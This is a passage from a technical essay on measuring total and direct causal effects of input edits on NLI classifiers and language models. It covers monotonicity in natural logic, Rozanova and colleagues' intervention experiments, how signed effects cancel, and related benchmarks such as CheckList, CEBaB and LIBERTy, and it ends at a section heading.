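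Current models usually write out their reasoning before answering, which introduces a mediator that the one-token prompts of 2023 excluded. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) inserted mathematical errors into the written steps without changing the problems. Accuracy fell by 7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 3 per cent for Qwen3-235B, compared with 35 to 58 per cent for three models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters. The larger models evidently recovered from most of the inserted errors, so the preceding steps alone did not determine their final answers.

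## Input edits in natural language inference

Researchers can use the same method outside arithmetic wherever a rule determines the correct answer. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. A premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every situation that the premise describes. Most NLI datasets take their gold labels from human judgement, but for some sentence pairs the label follows from logic. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) uses such pairs to adapt Stolfo and colleagues' framework to eight NLI classifiers.

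### Sugar and brown sugar

"I do not have any sugar" entails "I do not have any brown sugar", because brown sugar is a kind of sugar. The reverse does not hold, since someone without brown sugar may still have white. Without negation, the direction changes, so "I have some brown sugar" entails "I have some sugar", but not the reverse.

The answer depends on two properties. The first is the relation between the two words or phrases that differ, written X ⊑ Y if X is the more specific, X ⊒ Y if X is the more general, and X # Y if neither includes the other. The second is the monotonicity of the context, which is the shared sentence with a blank, such as "I do not have any ___". Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI*, treat the context as a function f that turns a word into a sentence:

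- f is upward monotone if f(X) entails f(Y) whenever X ⊑ Y.
- f is downward monotone if f(X) entails f(Y) whenever X ⊒ Y.

| Premise word, hypothesis word | Upward context | Downward context |
|---|---|---|
| brown sugar ⊑ sugar | Entailment | Non-entailment |
| sugar ⊒ brown sugar | Non-entailment | Entailment |
| computer # pomegranate | Non-entailment | Non-entailment |

The answer depends on both properties. When the two words are related, changing only one property reverses the answer, and changing both leaves it the same.

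*Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019) lists "few", "at most", "without", "rarely" and "if" as sources of downward contexts besides negation. "Every" is downward for the noun that follows it and upward for the rest of the sentence, so "Every person bought a movie ticket" entails "Every young person bought a ticket". Two downward words can cancel each other, which is why "Not all new workers joined for a dinner" entails "Not all workers joined for a dinner". Contexts with "exactly" are neither upward nor downward.

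The gold labels are less certain than the rule suggests because linguists disagree about the monotonicity of some words, including "only" and "many". In *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, Choi (2026) classified 200 sentences by hand and compared the results with an automatic tagger's. About 10 of the 25 disagreements involved such words.

Ordinary readers do not always give the logically correct label either. Yanaka and colleagues asked three crowdworkers to label each of 15,339 sentence pairs, and all three chose the correct label for only 22 per cent of them. Some of the mismatches arose because workers could also reject a pair as unnatural. A classifier that gives a logically wrong answer may therefore sometimes agree with many human readers.

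### The causal diagram

The diagram of Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas has eight variables. Some of the letters had other meanings in the arithmetic diagram.

| Letter | Variable | In the sugar example |
|---|---|---|
| C | Context | "I do not have any ___" |
| M | Monotonicity of the context | Downward |
| S | Surface form of the context | The rest of its wording |
| W | Word pair | "sugar", "brown sugar" |
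| R | Relation between the two words | ⊒ |
| T | Surface form of the word pair | The choice of these words and not others |
| G | Gold label | Entailment |
| Y | The classifier's prediction | Whatever it answers |

The wanted paths are C → M → G → Y and W → R → G → Y. A classifier that followed them would determine the monotonicity and the relation, combine them by the rule and output the result. The unwanted paths are direct arrows to Y from S, T, M and R. An arrow from S or T would exist if certain words often appeared with a certain label in the training data. An arrow from M would exist if the classifier predicted "non-entailment" whenever it detected a downward context, regardless of the word pair.

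An arrow from R would exist if the classifier answered "entailment" whenever the hypothesis had the more general word, whatever the context. This shortcut often gives the right answer. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) counts general and specific words in two NLI datasets. In one of them, Levy/Holt, the hypothesis had the general word of a pair 92 times and the specific word 65 times when the label was entailment, compared with 56 and 101 times when the label was non-entailment.

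The experiments estimate the direct effects of S and T but not those of M and R. Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2023) acknowledge this omission in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models*, an earlier version of the study, and suspect that some of their classifiers use R as a shortcut. An edit that changed both M and R could test this. For example, the premise "I have some brown sugar" and hypothesis "I have some sugar" could become "I do not have any sugar" and "I do not have any brown sugar". The correct answer would still be entailment, but a classifier that used only the relation R would change its answer. None of the study's four sets of edits includes such a change.

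### Four sets of edits

The sentences come from NLI-XY, a dataset that Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues built by putting each word pair into every context where it was grammatical. They took the contexts from two existing collections of monotonicity problems and labelled each context as upward or downward. Most of the word pairs came from a third collection, and the researchers added some phrases by hand.

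Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas built an intervention set from a random sample of NLI-XY examples. For each one, they collected other examples with the same word pair and a different context, or the same context and a different word pair. They sorted these by whether the relevant property, and with it the gold label, had changed. In the table, a slash separates the premise's word from the hypothesis's word.

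| Effect | Changed | Held fixed | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCE(C on Y) | Context, monotonicity, gold label | Word pair, relation | 14,270 | "You can't live without fruit / strawberries" (non-entailment) becomes "All fruit / strawberries study English" (entailment) |
| TCE(W on Y) | Word pair, relation, gold label | Context, monotonicity | 22,640 | "There's a cat on the pc / machine" (entailment) becomes "There's a cat on the tree / fruit tree" (non-entailment) |
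| DCE(S → Y) | Context | Monotonicity, word pair, relation, gold label | 20,910 | "He has no interest in seafood / oysters" (entailment) becomes "I don't want to argue about this in front of seafood / oysters" (entailment) |
| DCE(T → Y) | Word pair | Relation, context, monotonicity, gold label | 25,960 | "There are no students / first-year students yet" (entailment) becomes "There are no people / women yet" (entailment) |

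Each effect is again the share of pairs in which the answer changed, so an ideal classifier would have a TCE of 1 and a DCE of 0.

The context edits start from only 400 examples, so the pairs are not independent, and one unusual word pair can affect dozens of them.

Many of the sentences are also strange, such as one about fruit studying English. Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues defend such sentences by arguing that the logic holds regardless of meaning. For example, "I did not swim in a person" does entail "I did not swim in an Irishman". They leave open whether a classifier should be expected to be systematic about sentences so unlike its training data. A classifier may change its answer in the DCE sets partly because the new sentence is odd, as well as because of its wording.

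### Changing the word pair

The eight classifiers derive from BERT, RoBERTa and BART, language models from around 2019 that are much smaller than current ones. Their developers trained them on large NLI datasets, mainly SNLI and MNLI, for which crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. The training data for InfoBERT and one of the RoBERTa models also included ANLI, a deliberately difficult dataset. Three of the classifiers were trained further (fine-tuned) on HELP, a collection of about 36,000 monotonicity problems introduced by Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019).

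| Classifier | DCE(T → Y) | TCE(W on Y) | TCE minus DCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on SNLI | 0.341 | 0.350 | 0.009 |
| BERT with HELP | 0.332 | 0.361 | 0.029 |
| RoBERTa, trained on MNLI (roberta-large-mnli) | 0.343 | 0.613 | 0.269 |
| RoBERTa with HELP | 0.276 | 0.754 | 0.478 |
| BART, trained on MNLI | 0.342 | 0.618 | 0.275 |
| BART with HELP | 0.268 | 0.766 | 0.499 |
| RoBERTa, trained on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER-NLI and ANLI | 0.294 | 0.682 | 0.388 |
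| InfoBERT | 0.291 | 0.674 | 0.384 |

BERT changed its answer in about 35 per cent of pairs whether or not the correct answer had changed, so its changes carried almost no information about the relation between the words. RoBERTa and BART changed their answers much more often when the correct answer had changed than when it had not. HELP improved both effects for these two models. For RoBERTa, the TCE rose from 0.613 to 0.754 and the DCE fell from 0.343 to 0.276. Even so, the best classifier kept its answer after nearly a quarter of the relevant edits and changed it after more than a quarter of the irrelevant ones.

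The RoBERTa model trained on four large datasets also improved on the one trained on MNLI alone, with a gap between TCE and DCE of 0.388 compared with 0.269. This increase is more than half of the improvement that came with HELP.

The benefit for word pairs was unexpected because researchers had credited HELP's benefits entirely to better handling of monotonicity. They based this on a 2021 study in which Rozanova and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the two properties from the models' internal activations. After HELP training, the probes' accuracy on RoBERTa rose from 59 to 84 per cent for monotonicity but fell from 84 to 76 per cent for the relation. The causal effects show that RoBERTa's answers nevertheless followed the relation more closely after the training.

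A large word-pair gap does not show that a classifier uses the relation correctly. Suppose a classifier predicted "entailment" whenever the hypothesis had the more general word. In a downward context it would be wrong about both "sugar / brown sugar" and "brown sugar / sugar", but its prediction would change between them, which counts in its favour. Swapping one pair for another with the same relation would never change its prediction. It would therefore have a high TCE and a DCE of zero even though its output did not depend on the context, a failure that only the context edits can expose.

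### Changing the context

The classifiers trained only on large benchmark datasets rarely changed their answers when a new context reversed the correct one. For roberta-large-mnli, the ratio of TCE to DCE was below 1, so its answer changed slightly less often when it should have changed than when it should have stayed the same. Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas attribute the ratio below 1 to sampling, since they estimated the two effects on separately drawn sets, and conclude only that the two effects are comparable. The RoBERTa and BART classifiers fine-tuned on HELP had the highest context TCEs of the eight classifiers.

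More training data of the usual kind did not have this effect. The RoBERTa model trained on four datasets was among the least sensitive to context, although this training had clearly improved its handling of word pairs.

The accuracy of roberta-large-mnli on NLI-XY was 59 per cent, about what two quite different classifiers would have scored. A classifier that always answered "non-entailment" would be right about 59 per cent of the time, because about 41 per cent of the examples are entailments. One that used only the relation would be right in nearly all upward contexts and wrong in most downward ones, for about 60 per cent overall.

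The word-pair edits rule out the first explanation, since a model that always gave the same answer would have a TCE of zero. The second fits Rozanova and colleagues' 2021 finding that models trained on MNLI systematically treated downward contexts as upward. However, the shortcut is a strong tendency that does not fully explain the model's behaviour, because the DCE for word pairs is 0.343, far from the zero that a pure relation rule would give.

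Yanaka and colleagues blame the training data, in which downward inferences are rare, although the words that create downward contexts are more common. Choi's tagger found words that create non-upward contexts in 551 of 9,986 hypotheses from SNLI's development set and in 3,329 of 10,000 from MNLI's. MNLI's training data therefore contains a great deal of negation, but presumably few pairs in which the negation reverses the effect of swapping a general word for a specific one.

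The HELP dataset contains many such pairs. Yanaka and colleagues took sentences containing words such as "no", "every" and "if", and used a program to replace a word with a more general or more specific one, or to drop a modifier, and then calculate the label. HELP has 21,192 downward problems and only 7,784 upward ones, and this imbalance creates the opposite risk. In their work on testing monotonicity, Yanaka and colleagues found that models trained mostly on one direction improved in that direction and got worse in the other.

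RoBERTa and BART had their highest context TCEs after training on HELP, so they must have learned to distinguish many of the contexts. If they had simply switched to treating every context as downward, they would have kept the same answer when an upward context replaced a downward one, and their context TCEs would have been zero.

### Benchmark accuracy and the cost of HELP

High accuracy on standard benchmarks did not predict a good response to context. The table gives accuracy as a percentage, using two labels because HELP does not separate contradiction from neutral. The last two columns show how Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas rated each classifier relative to the others. High robustness means a low DCE, and high sensitivity means a high TCE.

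| Classifier | SNLI | MNLI | Robustness to context | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 76.6 | 62.0 | Mid | Mid |
| BERT with HELP | 75.7 | 62.7 | Mid | Mid |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 93.1 | 94.1 | Highest | Lowest |
| RoBERTa with HELP | 73.8 | 66.8 | High | Highest |
| BART, MNLI | 93.5 | 94.0 | High | Low |
| BART with HELP | 72.7 | 80.2 | Mid/high | Highest |
| RoBERTa, four datasets | 94.9 | 93.6 | Highest | Lowest |
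| InfoBERT | 95.0 | 94.3 | High | Low |

The two classifiers rated most robust to context were also rated least sensitive to it. Their low DCE is unimpressive, because a classifier that makes little use of the context will give the same answer under any context edit. InfoBERT led the public ranking for ANLI in January 2023 and had the highest accuracy here on both SNLI and MNLI, but its sensitivity to context was low.

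HELP made RoBERTa and BART more sensitive but much less accurate on standard benchmarks. RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI fell by 27 percentage points and BART's by 14, and both lost about 20 points on SNLI. RoBERTa's resulting 66.8 per cent on MNLI is no better than a classifier would score by always answering "non-entailment", since entailment accounts for roughly a third of the examples in each benchmark. Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas suggest that training which discourages shortcuts may reduce benchmark scores, because shortcuts often work there. Such a large drop, however, probably means that the model also lost some ability to handle ordinary NLI examples.

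The order of training may be the cause. RoBERTa and BART were trained on MNLI first and then on HELP, whereas Yanaka and colleagues mixed HELP into the MNLI training data. Their BERT model's accuracy on MNLI's two test sets, with all three labels, fell only from 84.6 to 84.4 per cent and from 83.4 to 83.1 per cent.

On 30 downward problems from GLUE, a collection of language tests, the correlation between the same model's answers and the correct ones rose from −0.675 to 0.298 on a scale from −1 to 1. The negative value means that before training on HELP, the model tended to give the opposite of the right answer, as it would if it treated downward contexts as upward. A model can therefore handle monotonicity better without losing much accuracy, though nobody has reported the TCE and DCE of a model trained on the mixture.

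The results for BERT may be unreliable. The classifier was trained on SNLI but scored only 76.6 per cent on the two-label version of it. In the 2023 preprint, Rozanova and colleagues warn that NLI models number their labels differently and that they may have made an error despite checking. If they misread BERT's labels, its low accuracy and nearly equal effects could both be artefacts. BERT may instead be a weak model, and we cannot tell from the published figures which explanation is right.

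### Why signed changes cancel

The 2023 preprint and the 2024 paper define their effects differently. With Y equal to 1 for "entailment" and 0 for "non-entailment", the preprint wrote the total causal effect as a difference between two averages:

TCE(C on Y) = (average of Y after the edit) − (average of Y before it).

It defined the direct causal effect similarly, taking this difference separately for upward and downward contexts and weighting each result by how common that kind of context is.

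Signed differences suit a treatment that pushes everyone's outcome in the same direction, as a good drug might. But changing the context turns entailment into non-entailment for some word pairs and does the reverse for others. To see the consequence, suppose a classifier answers four inputs correctly, and a researcher swaps "I do not have any" with "I have some" while keeping the word pair in each input.

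| Original premise / hypothesis | Y before | Y after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| I do not have any sugar / brown sugar | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| I do not have any brown sugar / sugar | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| I have some sugar / brown sugar | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| I have some brown sugar / sugar | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The average of Y is ½ both before and after the edit, so the formula gives a TCE of 0 even though every answer changed, as it should have. A classifier that always answered "non-entailment" would also get 0. Reversing the word pair instead of the context produces the same cancellation.

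The signed TCE depends on the balance of labels in the sample. If a proportion p of the original examples are entailments and every edit reverses the correct answer, a perfect classifier predicts entailment for a proportion p of the examples before the edit and 1 − p after it. The signed TCE is then 1 − 2p. For an equally good classifier, it is therefore 1 if the sample starts with no entailments, 0.2 if 40 per cent are entailments, and −1 if all of them are.

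The signed DCE makes a classifier look more robust than it is when wrong changes in opposite directions cancel. If irrelevant edits cause as many wrong changes from 1 to 0 as from 0 to 1, the signed DCE is 0, the same value a perfectly robust classifier gets.

The 2024 paper avoids both problems by using the change of prediction, as Stolfo and colleagues had done for arithmetic. Because the labels are 0 and 1, this is the average of |y′ − y|, the absolute difference between the predicted labels before and after the edit. Changes in opposite directions therefore no longer cancel.

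In the sugar example, the perfect classifier now has a TCE of 1 and the constant one has a TCE of 0. The measure still doesn't depend on correctness, so a classifier that got all four inputs wrong before and after the edit would also score 1.

This correction changed the written definition but apparently not the findings. In the 2024 version, Rozanova and colleagues explain that they now define the effects the way they had calculated them in their experiments, and the word-pair results are the same in both versions. The new definition also matches the data more closely. The preprint's formula for the TCE allowed any new context, including one with the same monotonicity, whereas the TCE set contains only contexts that reverse the correct answer.

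### Negation and quantifiers in recent models

Recent studies of larger language models are relevant to monotonicity mostly because they test words that create downward contexts, such as "not" and "all". In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) tested how open-weight models handle negation in NLI. Each prompt gave one or three assumptions and a claim, and the model had to answer whether the claim was necessarily true, necessarily false or undetermined. If the assumption is "John did not visit PlaceA", the claim "John visited PlaceA" is false, but "John visited PlaceB" is undetermined.

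Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini Instruct and Gemma 3 12B exceeded 85 per cent accuracy on all three tests. The other four models tested scored below 60 per cent when the assumption and the claim described different events. These models are small by current standards, so the failures do not imply that the largest models fail similarly.

One of the tests resembles a comparison of TCE and DCE. Doan and colleagues gave the models a claim and three assumptions, only one of which concerned the same event as the claim, and added or removed "not" in one of the assumptions. They measured how much the edit shifted the model's preference for "true" over "false" in the raw scores from which a model calculates its probabilities. Editing the relevant assumption shifted Qwen3-8B's preference by 14.29 on average, and editing an irrelevant one shifted it by 0.39.

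The irrelevant edits left Qwen3-8B's answer unchanged in 98.9 per cent of cases and Phi-4 Mini's in 92.1 per cent. Measured as change of prediction, the direct effects are about 0.01 and 0.08. These are far below the values for RoBERTa and BART on word pairs, but the task is also simpler. Doan and colleagues deliberately left out monotonicity, so a model could pass their tests by treating "not" as a switch between true and false, without knowing that having no sugar means having no brown sugar.

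Negation remains difficult in other settings. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested recent open and closed models on questions with and without negation. In 37 to 71 per cent of cases, the models repeated their original answer, such as naming Madrid when asked for a city that is not the capital of Spain. If each negated question required a new answer, the corresponding total effect would be only 0.29 to 0.63. Models do much better on the NLI prompts of Doan and colleagues, perhaps because they only have to compare the sentences in the prompt, rather than avoid an answer they strongly associate with the question.

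Syllogisms are closer to monotonicity. If all A are B and all C are A, then all C are B. This inference replaces A with the more specific C in a downward position. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that six models judged the validity of syllogisms with more than 95 per cent accuracy, led by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 99.6 per cent. Five others scored below 70 per cent. Larger models were not always more accurate, since GPT-OSS-20B scored 99.5 per cent and Llama 3.3 70B scored 69.8 per cent.

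Given these results, the best recent models can probably follow downward inferences when a problem states the relation between the terms. An NLI-XY example does not state it, so the model must have learned that oysters are seafood. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) finds that models represent these relations unevenly, and identify the more general word in a pair better than the more specific one. Repeating the context and word-pair edits on current models would show whether that imbalance still affects their answers.

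## How far input-level effects indicate robustness and sensitivity

A high total causal effect (TCE) and a low direct causal effect (DCE) suggest that a model bases its answers on the right features and ignores the rest of the wording. The strength of this evidence depends on which edits researchers chose and what they counted as a change. For a classifier with two labels, ordinary accuracy also explains much of the gap between TCE and DCE, but the rest of the gap can be informative.

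### The gold label as a mediator

In the diagrams for arithmetic and natural language inference (NLI), the desired paths all pass through the gold label. But the gold label is a property of the text, and the model never receives it. If someone changed the answer key for the problem about Mark's trees from 25 to 32, the model would give the same answer. An experiment that changes the gold label can therefore affect the model's answer only by changing the text.

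A doctor can give or withhold aspirin whether or not the patient takes the drug, but researchers cannot set a math problem's gold label independently of its text. Suppose an edit has Mark plant 20 trees instead of 13. To compute the edit's natural direct effect (NDE), researchers would need the model's answer to a problem in which Mark has 12 trees and plants 20 more but the correct total is still 25, and no such problem exists. The controlled direct effect (CDE) is also undefined, because the two texts cannot share a gold label. Researchers therefore cannot split the edit's total effect into a part that passes through the gold label and a part that does not.

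If an edit preserves the correct answer, as when 9 and 16 replace 12 and 13, the label stays at 25 without intervention. The NDE, the CDE at 25 and the total effect then all equal the difference between the model's answers to the two texts. The DCE averages such differences. It is a total effect over a restricted set of edits, with nothing inside the network held fixed.

A high DCE can therefore come from imperfect skill as well as from a shortcut. If a model multiplies 13 by 10 correctly but calculates 65 × 2 as 120, the change in answer counts as a spurious association with the operands under the diagram, even though the model attempted the right calculation both times. Similarly, a classifier could apply the monotonicity rule perfectly and still have a high DCE for word pairs because it hasn't learned that oysters are seafood.

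Expecting the same answer when the label is unchanged also assumes that the text determines the label, which is true in arithmetic and logic but not everywhere. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon et al., 2026) uses medical forum posts generated from a causal model in which a disease causes symptoms. Removing a headache from a post does not change the disease, so the gold label stays the same, but a sensible doctor might still revise the diagnosis. All five models in the study shifted their predictions when the headache changed, by between 0.364 and 0.530 on average (the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, which can be at most 2). Under a DCE, these shifts would count as a lack of robustness.

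### Edits chosen to change the answer

The TCE is an average over pairs whose correct answers differ, so it does not describe the effect of a random edit. If a proportion q of random edits change the gold label, the average change of prediction is

q × TCE + (1 − q) × DCE.

For BART fine-tuned on HELP, the word-pair TCE was 0.766 and the DCE was 0.268. A random new word pair would change the model's answer about 52 per cent of the time if half of all replacements reversed the label, and about 32 per cent of the time if only a tenth did. These percentages are approximate for NLI because some edits belong to neither the TCE set nor the DCE set. For example, replacing "sugar / brown sugar" with "computer / pomegranate" in an upward context changes the relation between the words but leaves the label at non-entailment.

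Restricting the TCE in this way is still reasonable, because sensitivity concerns only the cases in which the answer ought to change.

### Changed answers and correct answers

With two labels, a classifier that changes its answer when the correct answer reverses must be right both times or wrong both times. With more than two possible answers, we can infer less from a change. If the correct answer goes from 25 to 32, a model that changes its answer from 25 to 40 gets the same credit as one that changes it from 25 to 32.

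A model that always gave the correct result plus one would have a TCE of 1, a DCE of 0 and an accuracy of 0. It would clearly be using the operation and the operands, so TCE and DCE would correctly reflect how the features affect its answers, but they would not measure whether those answers were correct.

### Edits of different sizes

The edits in both studies often replace whole sentences, so the length, topic and plausibility of the text can all change as well.

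Comparing TCE with DCE corrects for such side effects only if both sets of edits are about equally disruptive, which they may not be. For example, there are only four ways to write 130 as a product of two whole numbers, ignoring order: 1 × 130, 2 × 65, 5 × 26 and 10 × 13. Edits that preserve this product are limited to these pairs, some of which are unusual for a school problem, while edits that change it can use far more combinations.

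In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measured how misleading the side effects of rewriting text can be in studies of reward models, which score responses and help to train language models. In one experiment, they added typing errors to film reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite the reviews to start with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the errors. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which could be mistaken for an effect of changing the first letter.

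They correct for this by rewriting the text twice. When GPT-4o rewrote the corrected review to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions, both free of typing errors, gives an effect of zero. Across the dataset, the estimate from a single rewrite became more biased as the researchers added more errors, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

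The proof that the correction works assumes that the side changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature under study. The second assumption generally fails when the outcome is a change in the predicted label, because whether a corrected spelling flips a label depends on how close the score already was to the threshold. Researchers would therefore do better to apply the correction to scores or probabilities than to labels.

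Sometimes it is impossible to change a feature without changing the surrounding text. Words such as "not" and "every" determine a sentence's monotonicity, so the monotonicity cannot change while all the wording stays fixed. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) describes a related trade-off between fidelity and overlap. The more fully a researcher's description captures the surrounding text (fidelity), the fewer comparable texts exist with and without the feature (overlap).

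### What accuracy alone predicts

A classifier that is often right tends to have a higher TCE than DCE, whatever features it uses. This baseline difference is easy to calculate for two labels. Let p₁ be the rate at which a classifier predicts "entailment" when that is the gold label, and p₀ the rate when it is not. Suppose the predictions for the two inputs in a pair are independent given the gold labels.

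In a TCE pair, one input is an entailment and the other is not. The predictions differ if the classifier is right about both or wrong about both:

TCE = p₁(1 − p₀) + (1 − p₁)p₀ = p₁ + p₀ − 2p₁p₀.

In a DCE pair, both inputs have the same label. The predictions differ with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁) if both are entailments and 2p₀(1 − p₀) if neither is. If the two kinds of pair are equally common,

DCE = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀) = p₁ + p₀ − p₁² − p₀².

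Subtracting gives

TCE − DCE = p₁² + p₀² − 2p₁p₀ = (p₁ − p₀)².

On a sample with equal numbers of each label, accuracy is ½ + (p₁ − p₀)/2. Under these assumptions, the gap therefore depends only on accuracy, and it is the same at 85 per cent accuracy as at 15 per cent. The table applies the formula to four of Rozanova and colleagues' word-pair results, assuming each classifier does better than chance.

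| Classifier | TCE − DCE | Implied p₁ − p₀ | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on SNLI | 0.009 | 0.09 | 55% |
| RoBERTa, trained on MNLI | 0.269 | 0.52 | 76% |
| InfoBERT | 0.384 | 0.62 | 81% |
| BART with HELP | 0.499 | 0.71 | 85% |

RoBERTa's implied accuracy is far too high. Its actual accuracy on NLI-XY was 59 per cent, and about 41 per cent of the examples were entailments. Even if it recognised every entailment, it must have wrongly predicted "entailment" for about 69 per cent of the other examples. The difference p₁ − p₀ could then be at most 0.31 and the gap at most 0.09, but the published gap is three times as large.

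The two inputs in a pair are not independent, because they share a context. A classifier may do well in some contexts and badly in others, so p₁ and p₀ vary. Let d be the value of p₁ − p₀ within a single context. If researchers draw word pairs at random within each context and keep the labels balanced, the formula applies to each context separately, and averaging over contexts gives

TCE − DCE = average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d.

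Overall accuracy predicts the first term, and the second is the extra gap when the classifier's performance varies between contexts. The extreme case is the classifier that uses only the relation between the words. With related word pairs, d is 1 in upward contexts, where the classifier is always right, and −1 in downward contexts, where it is always wrong. If both kinds of context are equally common, the average of d is 0 and accuracy is 50 per cent, but the gap is 1.

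RoBERTa's excess gap fits a milder version of this pattern, the shortcut that Rozanova and colleagues suspected. The calculation is rough because the edited pairs may not represent NLI-XY as a whole. Researchers could test the explanation directly by reporting p₁ and p₀ separately for upward and downward contexts, which would also restore the sign that squaring removes.

The formulas also imply that TCE + DCE = 1 − (1 − p₁ − p₀)², which can't exceed 1, even when averaged over contexts. The published sums with HELP are 1.034 for BART and 1.030 for RoBERTa. Either the labels or contexts in the two sets were unevenly balanced, or sampling error pushed the sums above the limit. The excess is small, but it is a reason to treat the implied accuracies as approximate.

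### Whether the TCE can be smaller than the DCE

Even when both effects are properly defined, a total effect can be smaller than the direct effect it contains, because two paths can change the output in opposite directions. Suppose a film classifier's score is 0.3 + 0.4x − 0.3m, where x is 1 if the review contains "superb" and m is an internal unit that switches on with the word. Adding the word raises the score from 0.3 to 0.4, a total effect of 0.1. With the unit held off, the score rises to 0.7, so the natural direct effect (NDE) is 0.4. If the classifier outputs "positive" above 0.5, adding the word changes the label only when the unit is held off.

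TCE and DCE are even less constrained, because they come from different pairs of inputs and neither contains the other. Rozanova and colleagues found a TCE slightly below the DCE for RoBERTa's context edits and attributed it to separate sampling. This is plausible because the true value of TCE minus DCE is about zero for a classifier that ignores the context, so chance can easily make the measured value slightly negative.

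The TCE can also be smaller than the DCE without sampling error or a mistake in the calculation. Suppose a classifier predicts "entailment" for 40 per cent of entailments and 20 per cent of non-entailments. If its errors are independent, its TCE is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. The probability that its predictions differ is 0.48 for a pair of entailments and 0.32 for a pair of non-entailments. With equal numbers of each, the DCE is 0.40. If 80 per cent of the DCE pairs are entailments, the DCE is 0.448, which is above the TCE, and collecting more pairs in the same proportions would not change this. A ratio near 1 is still a sign of poor sensitivity, whether it is above or below 1.

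### Behavioural tests without a causal diagram

Other researchers had compared models' answers to related inputs before anyone called the results causal effects. In 2020, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced CheckList, a method of testing language models much as engineers test software. Its invariance tests make an edit that should not affect the prediction and count how often the prediction changes, which is the same quantity as the DCE. Its directional tests specify which way the prediction should move, so they are stricter than a TCE that counts any change of answer.

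Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets in the same year. Experts make small edits to test examples, usually changing the gold label, and a model passes a set only if it answers every example in it correctly. This test does not count pairs in which the model is wrong both times, which can be common. If a classifier is right 55 per cent of the time on each label and its errors are independent, it changes its answer in about half of all label-reversing pairs, and is wrong both times in two fifths of those.

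Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) had people revise texts just enough to fit a different label, and used the revised texts for both training and testing. Stolfo and colleagues say that this kind of annotation would be the ideal way to isolate the effect of the operation in a word problem. A small edit can still change more than the intended feature, but it leaves fewer other explanations for a changed answer than a new story does.

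### Measuring effects against a known target

A TCE of 1 is ideal only when every edit should reverse the answer. For graded judgements, a model can respond too much as well as too little. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark that allows for both errors. Crowdworkers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews to change the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise while keeping everything else the same, which brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five people rated each text from one to five stars, so the researchers could compare the change in a model's predictions with the change in human ratings.

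| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Change in human rating (stars) | Change in BERT's prediction (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues say the two sets of figures are well aligned. The order is the same, but BERT's response to service was about 45 per cent larger than the human response. Under a change-of-prediction TCE, this excess would have counted as extra sensitivity.

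The signed averages work here because better food should never lower a rating, so the changes do not cancel as they did in the sugar example. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which measures how concepts in a question affect a language model's answers, notes a similar difficulty because the same change may favour a candidate in one question and count against that candidate in another.

CEBaB also tests methods that try to predict the effect of an edit without the edited text. One of them, CausaLM (Feder et al., 2021), trains a new version of the model to forget a concept while retaining other concepts that tend to occur with it, then compares the predictions of the two versions. It can estimate the effect of removing a concept but not of reversing it, and the new version may differ from the original in other ways.

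Abraham and colleagues found that CausaLM and most of the other methods could not outperform a simple baseline, which replaces the edited review with a different real review that has the desired opinions on all four aspects. This is much like swapping whole templates, so the result gives that practice some support. The support is limited because a substitute can outperform weak methods and still be inaccurate. When Toker and colleagues tested a similar baseline on their own data, its average error was 0.45, where 0 is perfect, and it ordered two effects correctly 69 per cent of the time. The best method in their study had an error of 0.34 and ordered them correctly 74 per cent of the time.

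Toker and colleagues consider even CEBaB's human edits imperfect references. In *LIBERTy*, they write equations that determine how concepts such as gender, education and work experience affect one another, and GPT-4o turns the resulting values into text. To change one concept, they recalculate every concept it affects and generate the text again with the same random inputs. The effects are exact for this artificial process, which may not resemble the real one.

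The choice of reference affects which methods look best. In earlier research on CEBaB, asking a language model to write the edited text worked better than finding a similar existing text, but the reverse was true on *LIBERTy*. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human editors, which helps only when human edits are the standard.

They also compared the models' sensitivity with the true effects in the data. For gender in the workplace-violence dataset, the true effect was 1.271, and a small Qwen model trained on the data came close at 1.314. For age in the CV dataset, the true effect was 0.913, but the same model reached only 0.503. GPT-4o, which was not trained on the data, was usually less sensitive to race, gender and age, and the researchers attribute this to deliberate training against bias. That explanation does not fit GPT-4o's sensitivity to race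 in the workplace-violence data, which was 0.724, the highest of the five models and well above the true effect of 0.484.

### What the causal diagram adds

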